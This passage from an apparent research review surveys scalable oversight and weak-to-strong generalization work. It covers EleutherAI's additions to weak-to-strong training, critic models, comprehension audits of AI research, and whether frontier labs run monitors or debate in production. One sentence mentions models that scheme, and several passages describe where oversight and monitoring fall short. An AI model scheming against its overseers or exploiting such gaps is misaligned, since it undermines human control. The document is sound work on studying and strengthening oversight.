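OpenAI's current priorities among these methods are harder to determine. Its best-known experiments, on weak-to-strong training, critics and checkability, date from 2023 and 2024, and Leike, who worked on them, has since moved to Anthropic. The experiments show what one team chose to test at the time, but they don't establish how OpenAI would rank combinations in 2026.

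The reasons Kirchner and colleagues gave for using small models still hold. Developers already use language models to help judge other models, which is easier to scale up than human judgement alone. Small models also let researchers vary the gap between supervisor and student, which they can't easily do with people. A group that worries mainly about outputs too complicated for anyone to check has good reason to value such experiments, because it can see how wide the gap can get before checking fails.

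AISI calls for experiments in test settings with small student models, without ranking the combinations. Such tests would need less compute, so outsiders could repeat results that now come from a few companies, but the models may be too small to behave like the ones that matter. AISI also wants to know when good behaviour on tested questions guarantees good behaviour elsewhere.

### What do independent researchers put first?

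Independent researchers have no common list of priorities, but several groups want better ways to check methods before developing more. EleutherAI tried a range of additions to weak-to-strong training, and almost none helped consistently. In one, the student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy of the student trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this did not reliably improve results. In another, the researchers dropped the 10% of labels that a simple classifier using the student's activations disagreed with most, and the results were usually worse.

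EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything these models know about the tasks. It also argues that developers need a validation set more reliable than ordinary human supervision, because the effect of each addition to this training varied so much between datasets. This is a strong argument for using scalable oversight first, at least on a sample of the hard tasks. Developers could use assisted judgements to check how the student generalized, even if they couldn't afford them for all the training data.

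Goel and colleagues put more weight on shared blind spots. They ask developers to publish each model's answer to every test question, since overall scores don't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Developers could then choose a critic that catches errors the judge misses, rather than just the most accurate one.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that only 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization. With so few people, an experiment may be missing only because nobody has had time to run it. The review also classifies the field as aiming at the average case. This aim makes sense for researchers who expect models to be mostly cooperative but poorly supervised, but it is not enough for those who expect models to scheme.

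Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry about a different failure. They think the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before individual pieces become too difficult for experts. If a person needs ten minutes to understand one change to a program, understanding 1,000 changes takes about four working weeks, even if every one of them is simple.

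Their solution is an oral examination in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. This tests whether anyone understands what the AI did, which a high PGR doesn't show. A debate that needs a human judge would add to the workload these audits are meant to protect people from, so researchers who share this worry have more reason to favour methods that make more use of a small number of human judgements.

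### Do frontier laboratories use these methods in production?

Bodkin and colleagues also claimed in October 2026 that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using such scalable oversight protocols in production. They made this claim in one sentence and didn't report a survey of laboratories' documents.

The claim fits what the laboratories say about the more elaborate methods. Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used the production training system but was only an experiment. Shah and Farquhar list monitoring and safety probes among the work their team has put into production, but describe debate as research.

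Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as scalable oversight. Laboratories have used it for years if the term includes any AI help with supervision, such as the reward models and monitors Leike described in 2024. If it requires a protocol such as debate or recursive task decomposition, the claim seems right, judging by the public record.

The public record may also leave out a lot. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, and Shah and Farquhar say that most of their team's work on developing mitigations is unpublished.
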